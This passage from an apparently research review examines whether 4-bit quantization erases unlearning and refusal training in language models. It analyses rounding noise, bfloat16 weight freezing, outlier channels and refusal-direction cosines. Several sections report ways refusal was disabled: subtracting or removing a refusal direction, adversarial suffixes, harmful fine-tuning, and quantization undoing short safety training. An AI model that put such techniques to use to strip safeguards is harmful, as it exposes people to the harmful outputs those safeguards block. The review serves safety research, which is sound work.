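The earlier example, in which a change of 0.02 survived a step of 0.1 on average, holds more generally. Suppose training raises a weight by d, the step is s, and the weight is equally likely to start anywhere in its bin. It crosses the boundary only if it starts within d of the top, which has probability d/s. If it crosses, its rounded value jumps by the full step s. The average change after rounding is therefore

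(d/s) × s = d

which is the same as before rounding. What rounding adds is noise, with a variance of s·d − d² for each weight. Yuan and Yuan give a proof of both results and trace them to work on signal processing from 1964.

The noise matters less when many weights act together. The table applies the formulas to one row of a typical weight matrix, with 4,096 weights whose changes all push an output in the same direction. These figures are the author's own calculations and assume that the weights are spread evenly within their bins. The table reports the noise as one standard deviation.

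| Change d | Step s | Weights that cross a boundary | Summed change | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 410 | 4.1 | 0.19 |
| 0.0000297 (*QUAIL*) | 0.268 (*QUAIL*) | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| 0.0000297 (*QUAIL*) | 0.007 (groups of 128) | 17 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

In the first row, 90% of the weights round to the same value as before, but the summed change is still more than 20 times the noise. The noise is larger than the change with Mishra and Mehreen's rounding step, but with a realistic step the same tiny changes add up to about four times the noise.

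If training changes each of n weights by d, and the rounding step is s, the ratio of summed change to rounding noise is √(n·d/(s − d)). Whether the change survives rounding depends on its size relative to the step and on the number of weights changed. A high share of unchanged values, such as the 99.9% that Mishra and Mehreen report, doesn't show that the training has been lost, because the few weights that cross a rounding boundary each move by a full step.

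### Why unlearning fails anyway

The forgotten text returns after quantization, which shouldn't happen if small weight changes survive on average. Yuan and Yuan trace the contradiction to the assumption that weights are spread evenly within their bins. In the unlearning experiments, almost all the weights that moved were close to zero, and a coarse quantizer rounds those weights to zero both before and after training.

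The cause is a rounding problem during training itself. Many unlearning programs store the weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format whose values lie further apart as they get larger. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about 0.00006 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the weight rounds back to its old value. Later steps of the same size are rounded away too, so the weight never changes, however long training lasts. Near 0.002, the gap is only about 0.000015, so the same step does change the weight.

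Yuan and Yuan found that 83% of the weights did not change in the program that Zhang and colleagues used, which matches the share that Mishra and Mehreen measured. About 99% of the weights that did change started within 0.004 of zero.

They then changed only how the program stored each updated weight. It rounded up or down at random, with probabilities that kept the average correct, instead of always rounding to the nearest value. They repeated the NPO experiment on news articles with three random seeds and quantized the resulting models with FP4 and GPTQ. FP4 is a floating-point format from bitsandbytes with a wide gap between its values near zero. For GPTQ, they used one scale for each row of a matrix, which is coarser than the usual one scale for every 128 weights.

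| Storage during training | Weights that moved | Copied-text score, FP4 | Copied-text score, GPTQ by row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round to nearest | 17% | 30.2 | 19.0 |
| Round at random | 92% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

All of these models scored zero before quantization. The randomly rounded models had forgotten more than they should, which could have hidden a return of the text, so Yuan and Yuan also compared models from earlier in training, when some of the text remained. In those models, FP4 raised the score by 24.9 points with ordinary rounding and by 2.1 points with random rounding.

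Random rounding also produced larger weight changes overall, so this comparison can't separate the size of the changes from their location. In a second experiment, Yuan and Yuan separated the two more cleanly by training a 1-billion-weight model in 32-bit precision, where no weights freeze, and letting only about 9% of the weights change. When they trained the weights nearest zero, FP4 quantization restored 26.2 points of the forgotten answers' probability. When they trained the same number of randomly chosen weights or large weights, it restored none. But in the 7-billion-weight model, training only the small weights reproduced only part of the FP4 effect, so the size of the changes matters too.

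The effect also depends on how many weights share a scale. Yuan and Yuan quantized one frozen model with GPTQ at several group sizes. The copied-text score changed by at most about 2 points with groups of 64, 128 or 256 weights, but rose by 10 with one scale per row. They ran this comparison with a single seed, and a separate privacy test did get worse with groups of 256. Zhang and colleagues had found that GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much text as simple rounding. Larger groups could explain why their result differs, but Yuan and Yuan say that Zhang and colleagues did not disclose their group sizes.

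The text doesn't always return, even under FP4. Yuan and Yuan also tested Zephyr-7B after training it to forget knowledge useful for cyberattacks. Its accuracy on questions about the subject was 34.0% before quantization and 33.4% after. In the layers they trained, about 80% of the weights were already very small, which meant far fewer of them froze.

### Do larger changes survive better?

Several groups have tried to protect unlearning by making the weight changes larger. This further tests whether rounding erases small changes, and the results are mixed.

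Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate only for the parts of the model most involved in producing the unwanted text. For the NPO variant described above, the copied-text score at 4 bits fell from 66.0 to 0. But the method could also badly damage the model's other abilities. With one gradient-ascent variant, the model's score on a test of truthfulness fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization.

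Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, froze the original weights and trained a small addition to each matrix. The addition is the product of two thin matrices, which confines the change to a few directions and makes a higher learning rate safer. They merged the addition into the weights before rounding. At 4 bits, a model trained this way with one variant of NPO scored 58.1 on the knowledge it was meant to keep, against 50.2 with ordinary unlearning.

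But their ordinary unlearning didn't fail in the way Zhang and colleagues describe. On the novels, two gradient-ascent variants had a copied-text score of 0 both in full precision and at 4 bits, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured 17.9 and 75.6 at 4 bits for the same two variants. On the news articles, several of the ordinary models had hardly forgotten anything even before quantization. The low-rank method may well be useful, but these results are weak evidence that it prevents forgotten text from returning.

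In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) updated only the layers that most affect the unwanted text and least affect everything else. With their method, 5.6% of the updated weights moved by at least half a 4-bit step, compared with 0.7 to 0.9% when they updated the whole model. Residual memory at 4 bits, on a scale of 0 to 10, was 2.44 with their method and 3.68 and 5.94 with two whole-model methods. Their score was still almost double the 1.24 they measured in full precision. The method from Zhang and colleagues, combined with NPO, performed equally well at 4 bits.

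Ranjan and colleagues assume that rounding always erases a change of less than half a step, but such a change can move a weight across a boundary if the weight starts close to one. Their count therefore misses many crossings. For one of the whole-model methods, they report a median change of about 0.16 steps. If those weights were spread evenly within their bins, at least 8% would cross a boundary, more than ten times the 0.7% they counted.

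Mishra and Mehreen tried a different remedy, a training penalty that pushes the model's output scores on the unwanted text at least a fixed distance from the original scores. Their results don't support their claim that this forces the weights across rounding boundaries. At 4 bits, the copied-text score was between 24 and 37 with the penalty, depending on its settings, and 24 without it. Many small weight changes can add up to a large change in the output, so requiring a minimum change in the output scores doesn't guarantee that individual weights move far enough to cross a rounding boundary.

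A newer method from *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) did better. At 4 bits, its copied-text score on the news articles was 5.8, compared with 46.4 for the original model.

### Is safety training like unlearning?

Safety training could change the weights more than unlearning does, even at a similar learning rate. Rates as low as those used for unlearning are common in ordinary fine-tuning. For example, in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of several chat models at rates of 0.000005 to 0.00002. The total change also depends on the number of training steps and whether they push a weight in a consistent direction. A developer's safety training probably runs for many more steps than an unlearning experiment, which may last only a few hundred.

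There is good evidence that the effect of fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact change to each weight. *BitDelta* (2024) subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the sign of each difference. It replaces the sizes of the differences in each matrix with one shared scale, which starts as their average. A short calibration then adjusts the scales so that the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model.

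This worked for models trained on example answers and for models trained with human feedback, a method used in much safety training. Scores on tests of truthfulness and arithmetic stayed within one or two points of the fine-tuned model's. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) gives each row or column its own scale, and its compressed models scored slightly higher on average than the uncompressed ones.

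These results support the averaging argument, but they don't come from ordinary quantization. BitDelta keeps the original weights in full precision and rounds only the changes, so its errors are about as large as the changes. A 4-bit build rounds the whole weight, so its errors can be hundreds of times larger than the changes.

Storing the weight changes from fine-tuning coarsely can also alter safety. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned safe chat models on harmful examples, then compressed the weight changes with BitDelta. The compression made the models less harmful again, in some cases by a large margin. Since it weakened the effect of training that had removed refusal, it could presumably also weaken a short course of training that added refusal.

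Yuan and Yuan tested that second case more directly by training a Qwen2.5 model to give standard refusals to harmful requests. They report that when bfloat16 storage froze most of the weights, FP4 rounding caused the same kind of loss as in unlearning. So rounding can erase refusal training under those conditions. The result may not apply to released chat models, whose developers may have trained them differently. Standard mixed-precision training, for example, prevents the freezing by keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights.

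Smaller projects may be at more risk. Five of the seven public unlearning programs that Yuan and Yuan examined store weights in bfloat16 by default on a single graphics processor. They also cite a report that recent versions of the Transformers library do the same in full fine-tuning. Someone who trains an open model to refuse requests, using a short run at a low learning rate, and then quantizes it to FP4 could lose much of the training's effect.

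Mishra and Mehreen, as well as Ranjan and colleagues, counted boundary crossings for unlearning, not safety training. Researchers could easily do the same for any model whose developer has released the weights from before and after safety training. They would quantize both versions with the same settings, then compare the change that remains with the change in full precision. Counting crossings would not be enough to tell whether refusal survives quantization, because the weights that cross may not be the ones that affect refusal.

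In released chat models, 4-bit rounding does not seem to erase safety training wholesale. The ability to follow instructions and hold a conversation also comes largely from fine-tuning, and 4-bit copies keep it. In Kadadekar's audit, judged refusal barely changed in the Q4_K_M builds. If 4-bit rounding generally returned models to their state before safety training, refusal would have dropped far more. Rounding could still erase a small late addition to a model's safety training while leaving the rest intact.

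## Do safety directions lie in small or large activation coordinates?

Refusal could also be fragile if it depends on small activation coordinates that share a scale with outlier channels, because rounding the activations would then damage it badly.

Available measurements suggest that the larger coordinates of the refusal direction account for most of its effect. But the studies did not check whether those coordinates are the same ones that make quantization difficult.

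### Outlier channels

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues showed in *LLM.int8()* (2022) why 8-bit rounding worked on small models and failed on large ones. They searched for channels with values of 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. In models with up to 13 billion weights, they found at most seven such channels, which they called outlier features. Values in these channels were up to 20 times as large as in other channels. In a model with 6.7 billion weights, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels.

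Outlier channels increase the rounding error in other channels because they set the scale that all the channels share. Suppose the largest activation at some token is 60. At 8 bits the step is 60/127, or about 0.47, so every value with magnitude below about 0.24 rounds to zero. At 4 bits the step is about 8.6, and every value with magnitude below about 4.3 rounds to zero. Giving each token its own scale doesn't solve the problem, because the outlier channels are large at most tokens. In a model with 13 billion weights, plain 8-bit rounding raised perplexity from 12.45 to 19.08, which was higher than the perplexity of a quantized model half its size.

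Dettmers and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the outlier channels in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8 bits, which brought perplexity back to 12.45. Abbas and colleagues found in their audit that refusal also held up under this method, but the models they tested all had fewer than 2 billion weights, and outliers may be less of a problem at that size.

### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found a few values that are even larger. They call an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For a short text, one layer of LLaMA2-7B outputs about 40,000 values, and at most four of them are massive. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2.

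An outlier channel is large at most tokens, but a massive activation appears at only a few. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier channels in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B using the 2022 definition, and none contained a massive activation.

Massive activations barely depend on the text. LLaMA2-7B's perplexity stayed at 5.47 when Sun and colleagues replaced these activations with their average values, but the model stopped working when they were set to zero. The model seems to use these values as constants, so a quantizer can store them separately without tracking small variations.

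*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations to a small number of early MLP blocks. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a single input channel to such a block triggers them. In one example from Llama-3.2-1B, channel 894 was 8.8 at the first token and about 1 or less at the others. Only the first token then developed massive activations, which can reach about 400 in this model. Mao and colleagues confirmed the pattern in six models with 1 to 32 billion weights.

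In some models, massive activations cause problems even without quantization. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Gemma-3 they exceed the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can hold, about 65,500.

### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces massive activations to individual weights, called super weights. It reports between one and six in each model it lists. Each is in a matrix that writes an MLP's output to the residual stream, usually in an early layer. LLaMA2-7B's super weight writes to channel 2533, one of the two channels where Sun and colleagues found massive activations.

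Deleting the super weight in the original Llama-7B shrank the massive activation by 75%. Restoring the activation recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also affect accuracy in other ways.

The table compares the effect of removing the large values each group of researchers found with the effect of removing other values as a control.

| What the researchers removed | Effect on perplexity | Effect of the control |
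|---|---|---|
| At most 7 outlier channels | Rose by 600 to 1,000% | 7 random channels: rose by 0.1% |
| 4 massive activations in LLaMA2-7B | Rose from 5.47 to infinity | The same number of median-sized activations: no loss |
| 1 super weight in Llama-7B | Rose from 5.67 to 1,211 | 7,000 other very large weights: rose to 6.08 |

The last control supports Lin and colleagues' finding that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) found the same in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. They deleted the super weights at the published positions in five models, and all five broke. In five other models, they deleted weights chosen by size alone, which had no measurable effect.

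Quantizers can protect super weights and massive activations with little overhead. With 8-bit weights and activations, Llama-7B had a perplexity of 5.83, compared with 5.68 at full precision. Keeping one activation value per tensor in 16 bits lowered the perplexity to 5.74. Yu and colleagues also found that AWQ already protects Llama-7B's super weight by multiplying it by 12 before rounding.

Large activations matter even when quantization rounds only the weights, because they multiply the rounding errors in those weights. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a single column of weights in Llama-2-7B caused 0.020 of the 0.067 extra loss from one earlier method. Its method keeps four such columns in 16 bits, which adds 0.00003 bits per weight. Not every model needs such exceptions. The 2-bit method in *Float8@2bits* (2026) keeps matrices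 with super weights at 8 bits in some Llama and Qwen3 models, but makes no exceptions in other families.

Refusal probably isn't stored in the super weights. Yu and colleagues found these weights at the same positions in the pretrained and chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, so they were there before safety training. A quantized model with a damaged super weight would also produce poor text, so an ordinary quality test should catch the damage.

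### Which coordinates of the refusal direction matter?

The most direct evidence on refusal comes from the study in which Siu and colleagues traced the direction to a minority of attention and MLP blocks. They also examined the direction's individual coordinates in four models. Each coordinate is the difference between a channel's average activation on harmful prompts and its average on harmless ones.

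Most of the coordinates formed a bell curve around zero, but a few were extreme. Phi4-Mini had one extreme coordinate and Qwen3-4B had eight, the most of the four models. By Siu and colleagues' definition of extreme, a perfect bell curve would usually produce none in a vector of this length.

They then tested how many coordinates they needed to disable refusal. They ranked the coordinates by size and kept the fewest that together made up 95% of the direction's squared length. In a separate test, they kept only the remaining coordinates. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model answered, as a percentage of the share it answered when they removed the whole direction.

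| Model | Largest coordinates used | Effect | Smallest coordinates used | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 50.9% | 101.5% | 49.1% | 1.1% |
| Phi4-Mini | 54.3% | 100.6% | 45.7% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.1% | 99.0% | 46.9% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 54.3% | 96.8% | 45.7% | 12.3% |

The larger half of the coordinates was enough to disable refusal, but the smaller half was not. This is only weak evidence against the idea that refusal lies in small coordinates, because the smaller half makes up only 5% of the direction's squared length. Using it alone removes only about 5% of the average gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction, and such a weak intervention would probably fail whichever coordinates it used.

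Siu and colleagues also conclude that the refusal direction is sparse, meaning concentrated in a limited set of coordinates. The figures don't support this well. The largest 51 to 54% of coordinates made up 95% of the squared length of the refusal directions, compared with an expected 55% for a random direction with normally distributed coordinates. Apart from a few extreme values, the refusal directions are therefore hardly more concentrated than a random one.

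The result is similar for a larger model. *Refusal Steering* (2025) examined a refusal vector in Qwen3-Next-80B, made with a different method, and found that its ten largest coordinates accounted for 1.9% of its total magnitude. This model's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, and the ten largest of 2,048 normally distributed values would account for about the same share.

### Are the extreme coordinates enough on their own?

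Siu and colleagues do not report a test that used only the one to eight extreme coordinates, but their other results suggest these would not be enough. When they used about 10% of the coordinates, chosen by size, they got at most about half of the full effect. In Qwen3-4B, 10% is roughly 256 coordinates, so the eight extreme ones would probably achieve much less.

In a different experiment, very few coordinates were enough. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, disabled refusal by subtracting a refusal vector from the activations at every token. They then set more and more of the vector's coordinates to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the attack lost only about 5% of its success on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, when they kept just 9 of the vector's 3,072 coordinates.

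They chose those nine coordinates by using gradients to estimate how strongly a change in each would push the model towards the steered reply, not by size. When they kept the largest coordinates instead, the attack held up until they dropped about 80% of the vector, then weakened. A coordinate's influence therefore depends on how later layers use it as well as on its size. The nine-coordinate result also comes from one model. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B, most of the effect lasted only until they dropped about 85 to 88% of the coordinates.

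Cheng and colleagues also dropped coordinates at random, and the attack remained mostly effective until about 40% were gone. They interpret this as a sign that many coordinates carry the refusal signal redundantly. This is mildly reassuring for quantization, because losing detail in some coordinates does not necessarily disable the direction. However, deleting coordinates from a vector that researchers add to a model differs from rounding the activations the model computes.

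### Are they the model's outlier channels?

Neither study compared the important refusal coordinates with the model's outlier channels. A channel can have a large coordinate in the refusal direction without having large activations. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones, so a channel with a value of 60 on every prompt contributes 0, while a channel that averages 0.5 on harmful prompts and −0.5 on harmless ones contributes 1.

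Some of the direction's extreme coordinates could still plausibly lie in outlier channels. If an outlier channel averages 61 on harmful prompts and 59 on harmless ones, it contributes 2 to the difference in means, even though its value changes by only about 3%. Channels with a wide range have more room for such differences.

In builds that round activations, it matters whether the extreme coordinates are outlier channels or ordinary channels that share a scale with the outliers. A method like LLM.int8() already keeps outlier channels in 16 bits, but the quantizer rounds the ordinary channels coarsely. *Steering Under Compression* (Bhandari and Wade, 2026) points out that quantizers protect structures that matter for accuracy, and that it is unknown whether they similarly protect the directions that control behaviour.

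Researchers could easily measure the overlap in a single model by listing its outlier channels and its largest refusal coordinates and counting how many appear in both lists. They could then remove the shared coordinates in one test and the unshared ones in another to find out which control refusal.

### A small coordinate depends on the choice of axes

Whether a coordinate is small also depends on the axes used to describe the activations. For example, the vector (40, 2, 2, 2) has one large coordinate and three small ones. A Hadamard matrix contains only 1s and −1s, and dividing the 4-by-4 version by 2 makes it a rotation. Applying this rotation to the vector gives a first coordinate of (40 + 2 + 2 + 2)/2 = 23 and a second of (40 − 2 + 2 − 2)/2 = 19. The last two are also 19, so the rotated vector is (23, 19, 19, 19), which has the same length as the original but no small coordinates.

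This reduces the rounding error. With 4 bits and one shared scale, the original vector has a rounding step of 40/7, or about 5.7, so it becomes (40, 0, 0, 0), with the three small values rounded to zero. The rotated vector has a step of 23/7, or about 3.3, and becomes (23, 19.7, 19.7, 19.7). Rotating it back gives about (41.1, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6). The large value is slightly wrong, but the small ones remain nonzero, and the error vector is about a third as long as it is without rotation.

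QuaRot and SpinQuant, two quantization methods from 2024, are based on this idea. Bhandari and Wade describe QuaRot's rotations as a way to spread out the activations' energy, and SpinQuant learns its rotations. At full precision, the rotation doesn't change what the model computes. If Q is the rotation, the software replaces an activation x with Qx and the next weight matrix W with WQᵀ, so the output is WQᵀQx, which equals Wx.

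A rotation Q maps the refusal direction r̂ to Qr̂ and each activation x to Qx. The projection onto the refusal direction stays the same, because (Qr̂)·(Qx) = r̂·x. If refusal had depended on a few channels with small ranges, the rotation would spread it over many channels with similar ranges, which should protect it from coarse rounding caused by outliers in neighbouring channels. But a rotation can't change how much the activations vary along the refusal direction. If refusal is fragile because that variation is small compared with the rounding noise, a rotation helps only by reducing the noise.

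Siu and colleagues randomly rotated the refusal direction, kept its largest coordinates, and found that removing these had only 1 to 11% of the full effect. They take this as evidence that refusal is aligned with the model's own axes. However, they rotated only the direction, not the activations, so the new vector no longer pointed in the refusal direction. Removing almost any random direction would probably have had little effect too. A rotation-based quantizer rotates both together, so this result does not suggest that it would damage refusal.

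### Massive activations and refusal appear at different tokens

Massive activations mostly appear early in the text, while researchers read the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Siu and colleagues used the last token before the reply, and Cheng and colleagues used the last, fourth-last or eighth-last token, depending on the model.

The template tokens after the user's request could in principle have massive activations. *COSMIC* (2025) notes that these tokens include newlines, and some models put massive activations on newlines and other delimiters. But in LLaMA2-7B only the first full stop or newline has them, and it is often in the request itself. In Mistral-7B, according to *House of Cards* (2024), the first delimiter loses its massive activations when the text begins with a special start token, as chat prompts usually do.

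If a quantizer gives each token its own scale, a massive activation at the first token doesn't change the step size at the end of the prompt. If many tokens share one scale, as they can in the attention cache, a massive activation could make rounding coarser at the end of the prompt. Outlier channels threaten refusal more directly because they are large at most tokens, probably including those where researchers read the refusal direction.

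Errors at the first token can still reach the end of the prompt through attention. Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, starting one layer after massive activations appear, most of the attention from later tokens goes to the tokens with those activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* adds that normalization turns these tokens into nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. Rounding them could then produce a similar error on every prompt, like the constant shift described earlier.

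## Does the refusal direction keep its orientation and its effect after rounding?

At 8 bits, the refusal direction barely rotates and still controls refusal in the two models tested. At 4 bits, it rotates by up to about 15 degrees in published measurements. It is less certain that the direction keeps its full effect at 4 bits, because the best evidence comes from directions that control sentiment and toxicity rather than refusal.

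### Cosines between the old and new directions

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) compressed Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B in several ways, including quantization with LLM.int8() and AWQ. For each compressed model, they recomputed the difference in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and again picked the best layer and token position. AWQ is usually a 4-bit method, but they report a 50% compression rate for every method, which implies 8 bits.

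For comparison, they also pruned the models by setting half of the weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights. Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs are on a sample of text. For that sample, they used either ordinary instructions or harmful requests with refusals. The last column of the table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each pruned copy answered. The original Llama-2 answered 16% and the original Llama-3 1%.

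| Model | Compression | Cosine with original direction | Same layer and token position? | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | LLM.int8() | 0.996 | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | AWQ | 0.996 | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.539 | No | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 0.351 | No | 17% |
| Llama-2-7B | Magnitude pruning | 0.337 | No | 60% |
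| Llama-3-8B | LLM.int8() | 0.990 | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | AWQ | 0.994 | Yes | Not reported |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, ordinary text | 0.902 | Yes | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 0.732 | No | 1% |

The gap between quantization and pruning is probably smaller than these cosines suggest. In four of the five pruned copies, the best direction came from a different layer or token position than in the original model, so the cosine compares vectors from different places. The one copy that kept both the original layer and token position had the highest cosine of the five.

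Chhabra and Khalili argue that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because they keep the original refusal direction. But they measured harmful replies only in the pruned copies and relied on earlier audits for the safety of quantized models. Their results also show that a direction's cosine with the original can be a poor guide to behaviour. Two pruned copies of Llama-2 had nearly the same cosine, 0.351 and 0.337, yet one answered 17% of the harmful requests and the other 60%. The cosine matched behaviour somewhat better under attack. When the researchers added strings of characters designed to defeat refusal, all the pruned copies answered more requests than the originals.

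Kadadekar measured the refusal direction at 4 bits, in the 11 AWQ and GPTQ builds from the audit described earlier. The cosine was above 0.97 in all 11, including the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, whose keyword refusal rate fell by 68 points.

This could mean that the cosine missed serious damage or that rounding did little damage. Kadadekar took both sets of activations from the same software, so the cosine would not reflect any refusal lost because the audit switched software.

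### Three other internal measurements

The direction was one of four internal measurements that Kadadekar hoped would identify unsafe builds without a behavioural test. Two of the others were the changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token and in how well its confidence was calibrated. Neither these nor the cosine separated the builds that lost refusal from the rest. The cosine's correlation with an index of changes in refusal wording was only −0.14, but with so few builds, a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.5 or 0.6 to be statistically significant.

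Kadadekar did find an effect in the remaining measurement, which compared the rounding error of "safety-associated" neurons with that of other neurons. The safety-associated neurons were the 5% in each examined layer whose activations differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Their rounding error was 1.39 times that of the others, a difference far too large to be chance. But the ratio was about the same in safe and unsafe builds, so it can't explain why some builds lost refusal and others didn't.

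The ratio may also have little to do with safety. A neuron's activation can differ greatly between two sets of prompts only if it is large on some of them, and large activations tend to have large absolute errors. Comparing safety-associated neurons with equally active neurons that don't respond to harm would show whether quantization affects the safety-associated ones more.

### What a cosine leaves out

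A cosine close to 1 still allows a sizeable error. Suppose the new vector equals the old one plus an error at right angles to it. If the cosine between the two vectors is c, the error is √(1/c² − 1) times as long as the old vector. That is 9% of its length at a cosine of 0.996 (an angle of 5 degrees), 14% at 0.99 (8 degrees) and 25% at 0.97 (14 degrees). These angles are still small compared with those between random directions, which in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of 90.

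The cosine also ignores length. If rounding halved the difference between the average harmful and harmless activations without changing its direction, the cosine would still be 1, but the model would have a much weaker signal for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Averaging readings across prompts can hide changes on individual prompts. Suppose two harmful prompts have readings of 6 and 4 along the refusal direction, and the model refuses when the reading is above 3. If rounding changes the readings to 8 and 2, their average is still 5, but the model now answers the second prompt. Kaya measured the reading for each prompt in 4-bit builds of two small chat models. The readings shifted in the direction expected from the change in behaviour. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, they shifted by about as much in a setting where behaviour stayed the same.

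The cosine describes the activations at one layer. Later layers turn those activations into a reply, and quantization rounds their weights too, so they could respond less strongly to the direction even if it hasn't changed.

Varshney shows with simulated data that other common statistics also miss some kinds of damage. One is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless one. Adding the same amount to every reading left AUROC unchanged but lowered the accuracy of a detector with a fixed threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Choosing a new threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to a large shift of this kind, but only 17 to 37% when the signal was instead weaker relative to the noise. Varshney therefore recommends plotting the quantized model's readings against the original's, which shows both kinds of damage and takes very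 little work.

### How much would two samples of prompts differ?

A researcher can get the same-model baseline that Varshney calls for by randomly splitting the prompts in half, computing a direction from each half, and taking the cosine between the two directions.

Varshney derives a formula for this split-half cosine. Let n be the number of prompts of each kind, d the number of activation coordinates, δ the true distance between the two means, and σ the spread of a single coordinate among prompts of the same kind. Each half has n/2 prompts of each kind, so its estimated direction has an error with squared length of about 4dσ²/n. The errors in the two halves are independent and contribute nothing to the dot product on average. The expected cosine is therefore about

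δ² / (δ² + 4dσ²/n) = 1 / (1 + 4d/(nρ²)), where ρ = δ/σ.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts of each kind, ρ ranged from 33 to 61 across layers. The measured split-half cosines were 0.979 to 0.994, within 0.0008 of the formula's predicted values.

Varshney then quantized the model and computed the direction from 89 prompts of each kind. At 8 bits, its cosine with the original direction was 0.9999. At 4 bits it was 0.965, while 200 random splits of the prompts within the 4-bit model gave an average cosine of 0.980 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The 4-bit direction therefore turned by more than the choice of prompts could easily explain. This is the clearest evidence that 4-bit rounding rotates the refusal direction, though it comes from one small model and a simulated quantizer.

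The same formula helps interpret the cosine of 0.996 for Llama-2, which Chhabra and Khalili computed from 128 prompts of each kind. Varshney mistakenly says the number of prompts is unreported and calls the cosine uninterpretable for that reason. For a model of Llama-2's width, the formula predicts a split-half cosine of about 0.967 if ρ is the same as in Qwen's best layer, or 0.987 if ρ grows with the square root of the width. All four published cosines for quantized models are higher than both predictions.

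Passing this test suggests that any rotation was small, but it doesn't prove that there was none. Each half contains only 64 prompts of each kind, so its direction is noisier than the ones in the published comparison. The original and quantized models were also given the same prompts, so most of the sampling noise should cancel. Without any rotation, the cosine would probably be even closer to 1.

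*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) provides another baseline, using steering vectors that reduce toxic language in two models with about 2 billion weights. NF4 moved the vector by 11 to 13% of its length, and 8-bit rounding moved it by 2 to 3%. The NF4 shift was two to four times as large as the shift from refitting the vector in full precision, either on random 80% subsets of the data or with new random seeds. But vectors fitted to two entirely separate samples would differ about 2.8 times as much as a vector fitted to a subset differs from one fitted to the whole. By that estimate, NF4 moved the vector about as far as refitting it on a new set of comments would.

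The table collects the cosines, including those of Bhandari and Wade, who studied directions for sentiment and for the length of the model's reasoning.

| Direction | Models | Rounding | Cosine with original | Baseline in the same model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | LLM.int8() and AWQ | 0.990 to 0.996 | None | Chhabra and Khalili |
| Refusal | Six models, 1.2 to 7.6 billion weights | 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ | Above 0.97 | None | Kadadekar |
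| Refusal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8-bit | 0.9999 | 0.983 | Varshney |
| Refusal | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4-bit | 0.965 | 0.980 | Varshney |
| Sentiment and length | Four models, 7 to 9 billion weights | 8-bit | 0.989 to 0.998 | None | Bhandari and Wade |
| Sentiment and length | The same four | NF4 | 0.945 to 0.990 | None | Bhandari and Wade |
| Toxicity | Gemma-2-2B, Granite-3.1-2B | 8-bit | At least 0.9998 | Refits in full precision | Makarov |
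| Toxicity | The same two | NF4 | 0.993 to 0.996 | Refits in full precision | Makarov |

The arrangement of emotion directions looks less stable in a pilot result. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compares the cosines between a model's emotion directions at 16 and 8 bits. The correlation between the two sets of cosines was 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B and only 0.215 in Mistral 7B. This test is more demanding than comparing each direction with its 16-bit original, because tiny rotations can change which pairs are closest if all the directions are about equally far apart.

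### Does the direction still control refusal?

Chhabra and Khalili repeated the removal and addition tests in their compressed models. Removing the recomputed direction made the quantized copies of Llama-2 answer many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Chhabra and Khalili report similar results for Llama-3 but do not show them. The tests used only 32 prompts of each kind, and the same prompts had helped select the direction, so the effect could be somewhat weaker on new prompts.

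The pruned copies also passed both tests, including the copy of Llama-2 that answered 60% of harmful requests. A single direction still controls refusal in a model that passes, but that model may refuse far less often than the original.

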